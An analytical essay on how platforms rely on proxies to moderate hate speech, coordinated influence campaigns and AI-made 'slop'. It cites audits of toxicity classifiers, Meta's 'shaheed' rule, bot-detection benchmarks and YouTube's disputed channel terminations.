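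A website sends a comment to Perspective, which returns scores between 0 and 1. The website chooses the score at which it acts, for instance by deleting the comment. It can instead pass borderline comments to a human moderator, and Jigsaw advises against leaving the whole decision to software (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, *Lost in Moderation*, 2025). Perspective handled about 500 million requests a day in 2021, and its users have included the New York Times.

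During training, wording becomes a proxy for abuse. The people who label a post often don't know who wrote it or for whom, and the model learns which words tend to go with their labels. Hartmann and colleagues searched HateXplain, a collection of labelled posts, for neutral terms for minority groups, and found that 85% of the sentences containing one were labelled hate speech. A rule that flagged every such sentence would therefore have a precision of 85% on this collection. If people on a platform mostly used those terms to describe themselves, and only 2% of the posts containing them were hateful, the same rule would have a precision of 2% there.

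The examples may also come from very few people. In one hate speech dataset that Hartmann and colleagues mention, one author wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one author wrote 90% of the racist ones. A model trained on those tweets may learn one person's habits instead of what makes a tweet racist.

### Early studies of bias

In 2018 Dixon and colleagues showed that classifiers could misclassify the mere mention of a group as an attack on it. They generated 77,000 sentences from templates, half of them toxic, so that researchers could change only the group a sentence mentioned. If "I am gay" scores as more toxic than "I am tall", the difference must come from the last word.

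In 2019 Sap and colleagues found a similar problem with dialect. Features of African American English were more strongly associated with hate speech than features of the English that white Americans typically use. Labellers' stereotypes can produce such an association, which the model then reproduces. In 2021 Dias Oliva and colleagues compared how Perspective scored the tweets of drag queens and white nationalists. According to Hartmann and colleagues, this comparison showed that Perspective systematically penalised the speech of LGBTQ communities, as well as counter-speech (posts that answer or condemn hate).

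### Testing filters with paired sentences

A single accuracy figure does not show which sentences a filter gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) therefore created *HateCheck*, a set of 29 tests that each check one ability of a filter. They chose the tests after reviewing earlier research and interviewing people from civil society groups.

Many of the tests contrast hateful sentences with harmless ones that have similar wording. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the examples "I hate women" and "I hate pizza". A filter that reacts to the word "hate" flags both. Other harmless sentences quote an insult to condemn it, or contain a reclaimed slur, which members of a group use for themselves. Some hateful sentences disguise an offensive word by altering its spelling.

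Röttger and colleagues found that Perspective had fewer weaknesses than the research models they tested but performed poorly on counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the method to ten languages. It left out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages had no direct equivalent, so researchers cannot test for this error simply by translating the English sentences.

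HateCheck did not cover implicit hate, which conveys contempt without slurs or threats. ToxiGen, a collection built largely to cover it, includes a sentence that uses statistical language to claim that a person's worth depends on the amount of melanin in their skin. The sentence contains no offensive words and does not name a race.

### What commercial filters flag and miss

In the broadest audit of the filters that companies sell or give away, Hartmann and colleagues sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024, using four collections of labelled text. The results for two of the collections show how much the errors depend on the kind of abuse. Civil Comments contains longer comments with mostly open abuse, whereas ToxiGen consists mainly of implicit hate, some of it machine-written.

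| Service | Harmless comments flagged, Civil Comments | Toxic comments missed, Civil Comments | Harmless sentences flagged, ToxiGen | Hateful sentences missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

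All five services missed more implicit hate than open abuse. Amazon's false negatives rose more than sixfold, and Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful sentences in ToxiGen. The threshold may be part of the reason. Given a random hateful sentence and a random harmless one from ToxiGen, Perspective scores the hateful one higher about 83% of the time, yet it classified only 62% of the sentences correctly. A lower threshold would have caught more hate but also produced more false positives.

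Half of the text in each collection was hateful or toxic, a far larger share than most websites receive. At that share, Perspective's error rates on Civil Comments mean that about 96% of the comments it flags are toxic. If only 1% of a website's comments were toxic, the same error rates would mean that about 19% of flagged comments were toxic.

The errors also affected some groups more than others. ToxiGen includes 200 hateful and 200 harmless sentences about Jewish people, and Google's service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. A website that used this service to delete comments automatically would have removed nearly all of these sentences, whether hateful or harmless.

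Hartmann and colleagues checked that the group terms themselves were responsible by replacing them with terms for a majority group and leaving the rest of each sentence unchanged. They used 25,738 pairs of sentences from Dixon and colleagues' templates and 9,190 from HateXplain. The word "gay" raised the score by 0.24 on average, enough to move a sentence from 0.50 to 0.74, above a threshold of 0.7. OpenAI's service showed the least bias. Terms for Latin American and Asian people had little effect on the score or lowered it, possibly because the training data contained too few attacks on these groups. Hate against them was therefore more likely to get through.

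A further analysis estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision. Words such as "gay" and "jews" made harmless sentences more likely to be flagged as hate, while "lucky" and "health" made hateful sentences less likely to be flagged. Two of the researchers then sorted 928 false positives and 1,086 false negatives by hand. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false positives. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of false negatives, depending on the service. These categories involve some judgement, since the two researchers agreed only moderately well when they sorted the same sentences independently.

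### Language models as moderators

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* explains that AI has advanced and that demand for a separate tool has fallen. Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and is not helping customers move to another service. Many platforms are turning to language models, which can read a whole post and apply a policy written in ordinary English. In principle, such a model can distinguish an insult from a complaint about receiving one.

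*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) tested three language models on HateCheck, using various definitions of hate speech. On average, Llama 3 missed only 6% of the hateful sentences in which symbols replaced letters, but it wrongly flagged 94% of the sentences that quoted hate speech to condemn it and 71% of those with reclaimed slurs. Mistral missed 27% of the sentences with symbols and wrongly flagged 77% of the quotations.

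In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) focused on reclaimed slurs. They used 300 posts, each containing a slur against women, gay people or Black people, which members of the targeted community had judged reclaimed or derogatory. They tested four general-purpose language models and four systems built for moderation, with Perspective for comparison. They measured each system's agreement with the community's majority verdict on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30.

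About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so a program that labelled every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two systems were more accurate than that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the systems' instructions. One moderation system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, though its developers designed it to check chatbot conversations, not social media posts.

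Adding the definitions helped four systems and made two worse. One of the four was Google's ShieldGemma, which estimates the probability that a post breaks a written policy. When Chance and Chang added a statement that reclaimed language was allowed, the average probability fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Much of the improvement came from treating all posts with slurs more leniently, which increases the risk of missing real abuse. Two other systems could not take such instructions, so a platform using them could not have corrected the problem by rewriting its policy.

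The community verdicts are less solid than these comparisons suggest. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) collected them for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* from 21 people recruited through networks for AI researchers. On a similar scale, the annotators' agreement with one another was only 0.21 for the slur against women, 0.15 for the slur against gay people and 0.06 for the slur against Black people. The automated systems also agreed with the majority most on the slur against women and least on the slur against Black people. Chance and Chang see this as a sign that moderation serves Black users worst. That may be right, but a model can hardly match the community's verdict when the community is divided.

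The disagreement arises partly because the posts do not show who wrote them. Chance and colleagues asked the annotators whether they would report each post if its author belonged to the group, and again if the author did not. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores were closer to the answers that assumed the author was an outsider. A platform could give the model more information about the author, such as their profile. But if saying they belonged to the group protected people who posted slurs, abusers could add that claim to their own profiles.

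Language models can also miss abuse phrased as an argument. *SoftHateBench* (2026) tests them on four tiers of hateful text, from open hate to hostility that depends on a chain of reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, flagged 78.7% of the text in the first tier and 10.7% in the last. The benchmark contains only hateful text, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%.

The models in these tests are weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer ones probably make fewer mistakes when the text alone shows whether a post is hateful, as when somebody quotes an insult and condemns it. But if judging a one-line post requires knowing the author's identity, and the post does not reveal it, even a better model has to guess, and the result depends on which model the platform has chosen and how it has worded its policy.

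### Meta and the word "shaheed"

In the classifiers above, the link between a word and abuse came from training data. Meta wrote one such link into its rules, for the word "shaheed", an Arabic honorific that many other languages have borrowed. It usually translates into English as "martyr", but people also use it for someone who dies in an accident, a war or a terrorist attack, and it can be a first name.

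Meta keeps an unpublished list of dangerous people and organisations, based partly on the US government's lists of terrorists and drug traffickers. Its rules used to forbid praise of anyone in the most serious category. Meta presumed that calling such a person "shaheed" was always praise and removed the post, but it allowed the word for everyone else. The harm was support for terrorism that might lead to violence, and the proxy was an honorific next to a listed name.

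In a request for advice to its Oversight Board, Meta (2023) estimated that this word led to more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. Meta based the estimate on the impressions of its policy experts and reviewers rather than on a statistical analysis. A review of two months of enforcement around the end of 2021 did find that removals for the word were the largest single category under the policy on dangerous people and organisations.

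Meta knew that many of these posts were harmless. Journalists in Pakistan, for example, use "shaheed" for people on Meta's list without sharing their views. Meta normally let users report on, condemn or neutrally discuss people on the list, but it did not apply these exceptions to "shaheed". A news outlet could quote somebody who used the word, but Meta removed the post if the outlet used it in its own voice. Each removal brought a severe strike, and Meta could close an account after several of them. Meta had consulted more than 40 experts and organisations in 2020 without settling on an alternative. It had no concrete data connecting such posts with violence, but the ban was easy to enforce because reviewers did not have to judge what anyone meant.

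The Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its moderation, called the ban overbroad and disproportionate in its opinion of 26 March 2024, *Referring to Designated Dangerous Individuals as “Shaheed”*. It gave the example of a resident who complains about the state of a local road. Meta would have removed the complaint because the road was named after a listed person and had "shaheed" in its name.

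The Board also commissioned an analysis of more than 12,000 public posts that used the word after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. Only two supported Hamas, and nearly all described Palestinian casualties without mentioning anyone on the list. The analysis shows how people ordinarily use the word, but it is weaker evidence about the posts Meta removed, because researchers could only see posts still on the platform.

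Some Board members dissented, pointing out that terrorist organisations do use "shaheed" to glorify killers, which can help them recruit. Others in the minority argued that, with so little data on either the violence or the mistaken removals, Meta should err on the side of safety. The old ban also missed some of the posts it was meant to catch. Cohen Montemayor (2023), writing for CyberWell, a group that monitors antisemitism, told the Board that posts combining "shaheed" with praise of listed people were still available on Facebook.

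The Board recommended that Meta remove a post calling a listed person "shaheed" only if it broke another rule or contained one of three signals of violence:

- a picture of a weapon
- a statement of intent to carry or use one, or a call to do so
- a reference to an attack on Meta's list of violent events

Meta had proposed six signals, including military language, which the Board considered too broad. Meta then tested the Board's three signals on real posts from its main markets. It accepted them in July 2024, concluding in *PAO on the treatment of the term “shaheed”* that they would catch the most potentially harmful posts without restricting speech disproportionately.

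These signals are still proxies. A news report on a militant's death often shows him armed, so the Board insisted that the exceptions for reporting, condemnation and neutral discussion should apply even when a signal is present. Reviewers therefore have to judge what a post means, which the old ban avoided. Meta had warned that reviewers might struggle to tell at scale whether a post with a photo of an armed man was neutral.

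After the change, the number of daily posts that contained "shaheed" and had more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The Board's data team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025, using 31,498 posts. It reported no comparison group, such as posts with a related word that Meta had never banned, so events in the news may account for some of the rise. The figure also doesn't measure how many of the additional posts glorified violence.

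Outsiders cannot check how accurately Meta applies the new rule in different languages. An Arabic-language classifier makes the first assessment. Meta used to test accuracy only for the policy on dangerous people and organisations as a whole, and a system can be accurate on average but inaccurate on posts containing a particular word. Meta has since begun to measure violations separately, but it declined to publish the results by language or region.

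### Bias and evasion

The errors in these audits are ordinary classification errors, since they would occur even if no abuser knew about the filters. Hartmann and colleagues' swaps are the most direct evidence of bias, because replacing a single term changed the score. The false positives under Meta's old ban were also ordinary errors, because the resident's complaint about the road would have broken the rule on its first day.

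A Goodhart effect occurs only if abusers change their wording because of the filter. They can misspell a slur, replace letters with symbols, or adopt an innocent word as code that regular readers understand. If the platform then filters that word, abusers can switch to another, and anyone who uses the filtered word in its usual sense risks a penalty.

The audits show which kinds of rewording would get past the filters. In the sample that Hartmann and colleagues sorted by hand, unusual spelling accounted for no more than 3% of the hate speech that any service missed. Indirect or unfamiliar names for the targeted group accounted for 8% to 15%. But the audits used fixed collections of text, some of it written by researchers or machines to test filters, so they cannot show whether real abusers chose such wording to avoid a penalty. To find out, researchers would have to follow the same accounts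 before and after a platform began to filter a term, and compare them with similar accounts on a platform that did not filter it.

Researchers can use Meta's change of policy to run the test in reverse. If supporters of terrorism had been using substitutes for "shaheed", they should have needed them less once Meta relaxed the ban. The 19.5% rise could mean that Meta was deleting fewer posts, that people who had avoided the word were using it again, or both, so it is not enough to settle the question. Some of those people may have been journalists, since the Board had warned that news organisations might avoid reporting on listed groups for fear of losing their pages. Researchers could count the substitutes before and after the change, and check separately whether news outlets and accounts that praise violence had started using "shaheed" more often.

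## Automation and coordination: the detection of bots and influence campaigns

In an influence campaign, an organised group tries to sway public opinion or politics while hiding who it is or what it wants. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations similarly. The harm is the deception, but a post praising a candidate looks the same whether it comes from a voter or a contractor running forty accounts.

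Platforms and researchers therefore look for signs that one operator runs many accounts. The accounts may all date from the same week, post far more often than most people do, publish nearly identical text, post at the same moments or share the same links within minutes of each other. Twitter also looked for accounts that had no confirmed email address or kept mentioning people who did not follow them, as Monje (2019), one of its policy directors, told the US Senate in *Testimony of Carlos Monje*.

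A high posting rate suggests automation, and shared text, links and timing suggest coordination, but neither is deceptive in itself. A weather service, for example, can openly automate its warnings. Deception also doesn't require automation or coordination, since one person can mislead people by hand with a single fake account.

### From similar accounts to clusters

Nizzoli, Tardelli and colleagues (2020) describe a way of finding coordinated accounts in *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election*. They collected about 11.3 million tweets by 1.2 million users from the month before the vote, then took six steps:

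1. They chose which accounts to study, in this case the 1% who retweeted most. These 10,782 accounts had shared 39% of all the tweets.
2. They chose a measure of similarity, based on which posts two accounts had both retweeted.
3. They built a network in which each account is a point and the strength of the link between two accounts is their similarity.
4. They removed links that carried little statistical information, which left 276,775.
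5. They used a standard algorithm to find clusters of accounts with strong links to one another. They then removed the weakest links and searched again, repeating this until no links remained.
6. They examined each cluster's structure and the hashtags its members used.

The measure of similarity gives less weight to popular posts, since two strangers may well both retweet the prime minister. Suppose account A retweets one popular post with a weight of 1 and one obscure post with a weight of 7. Account B shares only the popular post with A, and account C shares only the obscure one. B and C also each retweet one other post, so that every account has one popular and one obscure retweet. The similarity of two accounts is the sum of the products of their weights, divided by the product of the lengths of their lists of weights:

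similarity(A, B) = (1 × 1)/(1² + 7²) = 0.02

similarity(A, C) = (7 × 7)/(1² + 7²) = 0.98

Without the weights, both would be 0.5.

Earlier studies usually set one threshold and called every pair of accounts above it coordinated. When Nizzoli and colleagues tried one such study's threshold of 0.9, only six links remained. They instead treat coordination as a matter of degree, scoring a cluster by how many of its members remain as they remove weaker links.

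### Coordination without deception

The method found seven clusters. Four were large groups of Conservative, Labour, Scottish National Party and tactical voters. The other three were small but included most of the strongest coordination. One campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose, and another opposed a tax known as the loan charge. The third attacked Labour, mainly over antisemitism. Most of the loan charge campaigners were still in their cluster when only the strongest 10% of links in the whole network were kept.

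Nizzoli and colleagues conclude that every online community is coordinated to some extent, and that coordination does not imply harm. Among the pension campaigners, Twitter had suspended a smaller share of the more coordinated accounts, which may mean the campaign was genuinely grassroots. The method cannot distinguish a genuine campaign from a fake one. Nizzoli and colleagues cite a test by Vargas, Emami and Traynor of network measures that others had recommended for detecting influence campaigns. In realistic conditions, those measures could not separate the campaigns from activists and fan groups.

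Many honest groups have good reason to coordinate. Fans of a band may agree to post one hashtag at eight in the evening so that it trends. Newspapers with the same owner often link to one article within minutes. During a flood, the police, the fire brigade and the council repeat the same wording because different versions could confuse people. These groups would lose a lot if they stopped, because their purpose is to post together.

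### The errors of a popular bot score

Nizzoli and colleagues also found almost no relationship between coordination and automation. They measured automation with Botometer, which scored each Twitter account from 0 to 1, with higher scores for accounts that looked more like bots. Social scientists used it more than any other bot detector in the late 2010s, for example to estimate that bots had posted 19% of tweets about the 2016 US presidential election.

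Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested the version of Botometer available in 2019. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months. These included 1,018 American and German politicians, 955 obvious bots, and a set that Botometer's developers had labelled. They then resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, an estimate of the share on Twitter at the time.

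Some researchers had treated any account scoring above 0.76 as a bot. At that threshold, 41% of the flagged accounts belonged to humans, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When the sample included only the German politicians and the newly collected bots, which mostly tweeted in English, 76% of the flagged accounts were human and the tool missed about 90% of the bots.

The base rate accounts for much of this. At the rates in the first set of figures, Botometer would catch about 3,000 of the 15,000 bots in a population of 100,000 accounts and wrongly flag about 2,100 of the 85,000 people, or 2.5%.

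Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians had automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians above the threshold and found signs of automation in one account, whose owner had set her Facebook posts to appear on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts. The scores also changed from day to day. Over the three months, 27% of the newly collected bots and 7% of the German politicians had scores both above and below 0.76.

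Botometer's developers had advised against using a fixed threshold, and a later version performed better. These results show how unreliable public estimates of the number of bots could be, but not how often Twitter banned people by mistake, because Twitter used its own unpublished systems to decide which accounts to remove.

### Benchmarks that one question could solve

In published studies, the best bot-detection models scored almost 100% on some benchmarks, which are standard collections of accounts that people have labelled as human or bot. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that very simple rules, each made up of at most four yes-or-no questions asked in sequence, did nearly as well.

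On cresci-2017, one of the most widely used bot-detection benchmarks, checking whether an account had ever used the word "earthquake" was enough to separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy. The benchmark's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, which had found them because they tweeted that word. On other accounts, the rule would classify everyone who had never used it as a bot.

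Hays and colleagues also trained a more complex model on all but one of the benchmarks and tested it on the remaining one. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Benchmark | Questions in the simple rule | Accuracy of the simple rule | Accuracy of the best published model | Balanced accuracy after training on the others |
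|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| cresci-2017 | 1 | 98% | about 100% | 84% |
| caverlee-2011 | up to 2 | 91% | 99% | 57% |
| twibot-2020 | 1 | 82% | 87% | 55% |
| rtbust-2019 | up to 4 | 71% | 93% | 53% |

The result for cresci-2017 is higher partly because other benchmarks contained some of the same accounts. On most of the other benchmarks, the model did little better than guessing. From each benchmark it trained on, it had learned how one research team collected accounts, which was no use on the others. In twibot-2020, for example, the one question was whether Twitter had verified the account, because the researchers had automatically labelled verified accounts as human.

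The labels may also be wrong. Hays and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to call an account a bot if they disagree with its opinions. A model trained on such labels could learn to penalise unpopular views.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that benchmarks still often exaggerate how well bot detectors perform. It recommends testing detectors on honest people who post as often as bots but show no sign of coordination, and on accounts from a later period than the training data.

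### Twitter's search suggestions in 2018

A platform can also judge an account by the other accounts it interacts with. In May 2018 Twitter began using behavioural signals to make disruptive accounts less visible. Nieman Lab quotes Twitter's product lead, Kayvon Beykpour, as saying that the company considered interactions with accounts that broke the rules.

On 25 July, Vice News reported that several prominent Republicans were missing from the drop-down suggestions in Twitter's search box. They included Ronna McDaniel, who chaired the Republican National Committee, according to Reason (2018). People could still find the accounts with a full search. The next day President Trump accused Twitter of "shadow banning" Republicans, but Twitter had apparently changed the suggestions overnight, as PolitiFact recounts.

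Engadget's *Twitter again says it doesn't 'shadow ban'* (2018) quotes the company as explaining that some communities tried to boost each other through coordinated engagement, and that it believed such users had engaged with the politicians' accounts. Combined with the design of Twitter's search suggestions, this engagement hid the politicians. Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, gave a simpler explanation in his *Opening Statement to the House Energy and Commerce Committee* (2018). He said that the system considered "the behavior of people following these accounts", and that Twitter had decided this was unfair and corrected it.

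Politicians cannot choose who follows them, just as website owners cannot choose who links to them, so they could not have avoided this penalty by behaving differently. Supporters who tried to help may have made it worse. An opponent could in principle have planted the signal by getting disreputable accounts to follow a target, though Twitter did not say that anyone had. According to the written *Testimony of Jack Dorsey* (2018), Twitter did guard against one kind of planted signal by counting blocks only if they followed direct interactions between people, so shared block lists had little effect.

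The problem affected 600,000 accounts, most of them unrelated to politics. Monje testified that 53 belonged to American politicians. He mentioned ten Republican members of Congress and no Democratic ones, and said the rest were campaign accounts from across the political spectrum. Twitter denied that its systems considered political views, which is consistent with these figures. But a rule that ignores politics can still affect one party more if its supporters show the penalised signal more often.

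In early tests, the behavioural filters reduced abuse reports by 4% in search and 8% in conversations. Twitter did not say how much the follower signal had contributed, so outsiders cannot tell what Twitter lost by removing it. Twitter also switched off a related filter on its "Latest" search tab to improve precision.

### When accounts no longer repeat each other

Identical posts used to be a useful sign of coordination because an operator could copy a message much faster than write a new one. *TeleTwin* (2026), a simulation of crisis discussions on Telegram for testing detectors, points out that language models remove this difference in speed. Every message in a campaign can now be a new paraphrase or translation with no extra work. According to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026), coordinated accounts also vary the intervals between their posts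 and imitate the language of genuine communities.

Investigators have already seen real campaigns produce varied text in this way. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who generated seven different tweets with one prompt. Six of them appeared on six X accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that audience size probably mattered more than the use of AI. It could connect the six tweets because it had a record of the prompt that produced them, which X did not have.

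Detectors could compare the meaning of posts instead of their wording, and *TeleTwin* is partly meant to test how well this works. But a campaign may promote an opinion that many people sincerely hold. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports on operators in China who posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. A detector that groups posts by meaning might find these accounts however they phrase the complaint, but it would also group them with Americans worried about their own bills. The proxy would have changed from copying a message to sharing an opinion, which is far more common among honest users.

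Some researchers expect influence campaigns that need hardly any people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) defines a swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying their language, adapt to people's reactions and need little supervision. It forecasts that one operator could run thousands of AI personas.

In *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025), eight AI personas wrote short English replies on 180 topics from an online debate forum. The paper concludes that people could already run fully automated campaigns on ordinary computers, but the experiment did not cover longer exchanges or other platforms. According to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), the components of AI swarms were appearing by October 2026, but nobody had shown that autonomous swarms were in wide use.

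The campaigns investigators have described still depend heavily on people, and some are crude. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) found Chinese-language accounts on Japanese-language X by searching for text repeated word for word. This kind of search finds only operators who still copy text, so it cannot show how many others have stopped.

### Evidence beyond the text

Defenders reply that a campaign leaves other traces and that several weak signs together can be convincing. In its June 2026 report, OpenAI linked two groups of X accounts that had posted on different subjects. The accounts reposted one another, and members of both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. The accounts that quoted it were all created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appeared to have suspended them independently.

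The February report used evidence about who ran a campaign's Facebook pages. One page about Kenyan affairs was previously named "Farmtown5", which suggested that the operator had acquired it from someone else. Facebook also listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine for some of the campaign's pages about Africa. In terms of strategic classification, these signs are harder to hide than signs in the wording of posts, because operators can easily reword a post, but replacing a page that already has an audience takes time or money.

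Combining signs can also reduce false positives. Suppose that each of three signs appears on 5% of the 990,000 honest accounts in the earlier example. A rule based on one sign would flag 49,500 honest accounts. If the signs were independent, a rule that required all three would flag only about 124. The real number would be higher because the signs are not independent. For example, fans who join a platform for the same concert tour may have new accounts, post together and use the same slogans.

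New signs have similar weaknesses. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* proposes looking for accounts whose behaviour changes, which might reveal a page that has changed hands. But an honest person may also start posting about politics after years of posting about football. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* found that AI personas were more consistent than one would expect of people, and recommends using this consistency to detect them while it lasts.

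Operators are already trying to hide some of these signs. The Chinese operators in the June report had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed how to keep Facebook from noticing that their accounts were coordinated. In the February report, a user running a Russian campaign in Africa asked for text without em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. Someone removed the dashes from one of the campaign's articles on a Ghanaian news site and left a garbled sentence. These records are unusually direct evidence of strategic adaptation because they show what the operators were trying to conceal.

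Most of the posts in the June report attracted little or no engagement. But threat reports cover only the campaigns that investigators caught, so they cannot show how many others they missed or whether those were more successful. AI companies also lose their best evidence when operators run models on their own computers. One large Chinese operation used such models, and OpenAI learned of it only because someone connected with it asked ChatGPT to edit its progress reports. According to those reports, the operation had hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

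Correctly identifying a campaign does not settle who should be penalised for it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian campaign and a Russian one. The Iranian campaign used seven invented journalists and nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). The Russian campaign ran a fake research organisation in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the organisation's local employees apparently did not know who controlled it. They wrote much of its published research themselves, so a search for AI-written text would have missed most of the deception. If a platform closed every account connected with the organisation, it would also punish the people the organisation had deceived.

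## The look of AI-made content: demotion on YouTube and other platforms

With current video generators, one person can publish dozens of videos a day without filming anything. Viewers call much of the result "AI slop", meaning low-quality content mass-produced with AI. Platforms object to some of it because it deceives people, for instance with invented news, and to some because it is worthless but takes attention and advertising money away from better work.

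Platforms rely on signs such as templates, synthetic voices, recycled footage and the number of uploads. Some creators believe that staying off camera now counts against them too. In 2026, platforms began asking users which content looks like slop.

### YouTube's rule on inauthentic content

YouTube shares advertising revenue with the roughly 3 million channels in its Partner Program. On 15 July 2025 it changed the name of its "repetitious content" rule to "inauthentic content". According to PPC Land's *YouTube clarifies inauthentic content policy changes* (2025), YouTube called this a minor adjustment and said creators could still use AI tools.

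Part of YouTube's rule is that people should make videos for viewers' enjoyment or education "rather than for the sole purpose of getting views". Reviewers cannot see why someone made a video, so they look for videos that seem to come from a template, vary little or are easy to repeat at scale. YouTube's examples include slideshows with hardly any commentary, readings of text from other websites, and AI-generated videos that give "the impression of mass production" and add no original insight.

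Reviewers cannot watch everything, so they may focus on a channel's most viewed and newest videos, its titles and its description. If they find videos that break the rule, YouTube can stop paying the entire channel.

YouTube does not require creators to show their faces, but appearing on camera can help them under a separate rule on reused content, which allows borrowed material if the creator appears in the video or explains what they added. YouTube may stop payments if it "cannot clearly tell" that the creator made the content, so a narrator who stays off screen has to show their contribution in some other way.

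In July 2026 YouTube divided its inauthentic content rule into three parts, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). The first part, on generic or repetitive content, covers videos that repeatedly put characters in the same situation with the same outcome. Road Runner cartoons also fit that description, so reviewers have to judge how well a creator has used a formula. The second part, on "unsatisfying or off-putting" content, covers repetitive scenes of animals in distress and realistic images that trick viewers into believing a celebrity has died. The third covers AI personas that pose as human experts on subjects like health, law, money or politics.

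Some of these signs are much more closely tied to harm than others. A fake death report deceives whoever believes it, and an invented doctor misleads viewers about who is advising them, but repetition only suggests that nobody cared about the result.

Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said the policy applies whether a creator used AI, computer graphics or neither, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*. He also said the number of times people had flagged a video did not affect whether a channel was eligible for payment. If so, a hostile group cannot cut off a creator's income under this rule just by filing more reports.

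Besides withholding payment, YouTube can terminate a channel for "automated or synthetic mass-production", which its *Spam Policy* forbids. The policy's example is a channel whose videos use the same background music and repetitive AI images, and each video reads out an AI-generated script. The payment and spam rules rely on very similar signs, so the owner of a repetitive channel cannot easily tell which penalty to expect.

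### The disputed terminations of late 2025

In early November 2025 many creators complained that YouTube had terminated their channels and rejected their appeals within minutes. YouTube reviewed hundreds of the complaints posted on social media and the channels behind them. On 13 November it announced that it had upheld the vast majority of the terminations, overturned a handful and found no bugs, according to PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* (2025). Some of the upheld terminations were for mass uploads of auto-generated or low-value videos, and some were for copying other creators' videos with minimal edits.

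YouTube was judging its own decisions here, and only those that people had disputed in public. It terminated 12 million channels in 2025, and Creator Handbook's *YouTube addresses AI moderation concerns* notes that YouTube gave no figure for how many terminations it later reversed. If one in a thousand was a mistake, YouTube removed 12,000 legitimate channels.

YouTube has admitted some of its mistakes. On 9 December 2025 it terminated the channel of SplashPlate, who makes Pokémon videos, and told him that the decision was final. The next day it restored the channel and acknowledged that he was "not in violation" of its terms. PPC Land's *YouTube CEO defends AI moderation as creators lose channels overnight* (2025) explains that another channel had copied one of his videos, watermark included, and YouTube's software apparently classified SplashPlate as re-uploading banned content.

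Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* lists other reversals. YouTube restored Final Verdict, a film analysis channel that it had terminated for spam, and admitted an error after restricting the streamer ProkoTV. Some creators got their channels back only after their posts on X or Reddit attracted attention, which people with few followers find harder to get.

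These cases show that YouTube makes mistakes, but not that the look of AI-made content caused them. SplashPlate, for example, lost his channel because YouTube thought he was evading an earlier ban. The case of Nani Josh, an animator, may be a closer example. YouTube terminated Josh's channel, which had 650,000 subscribers, for "spam and scam", although Josh says every video was original. Without YouTube's evidence, outsiders cannot tell what triggered the penalty or who is right.

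YouTube rejected Josh's appeal in five minutes. Many creators infer from such speed that no person reads their appeals, but YouTube says its staff review them manually. YouTube does send automatic replies to people who appeal again after a rejection. That would explain some of the fastest answers, but not those to first appeals. A reviewer might also reject a blatant case in five minutes. The speed is a good reason for suspicion, but it does not show that any particular decision was wrong.

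The creator of Chase Car, a news channel about electric vehicles, describes a longer dispute. An automated system stopped the channel's payments, a human reviewer cleared the channel, and months later YouTube terminated it for spam. The creator says that a dispute body certified under EU law found that the termination "was not rightful", and that YouTube had not acted on the ruling.

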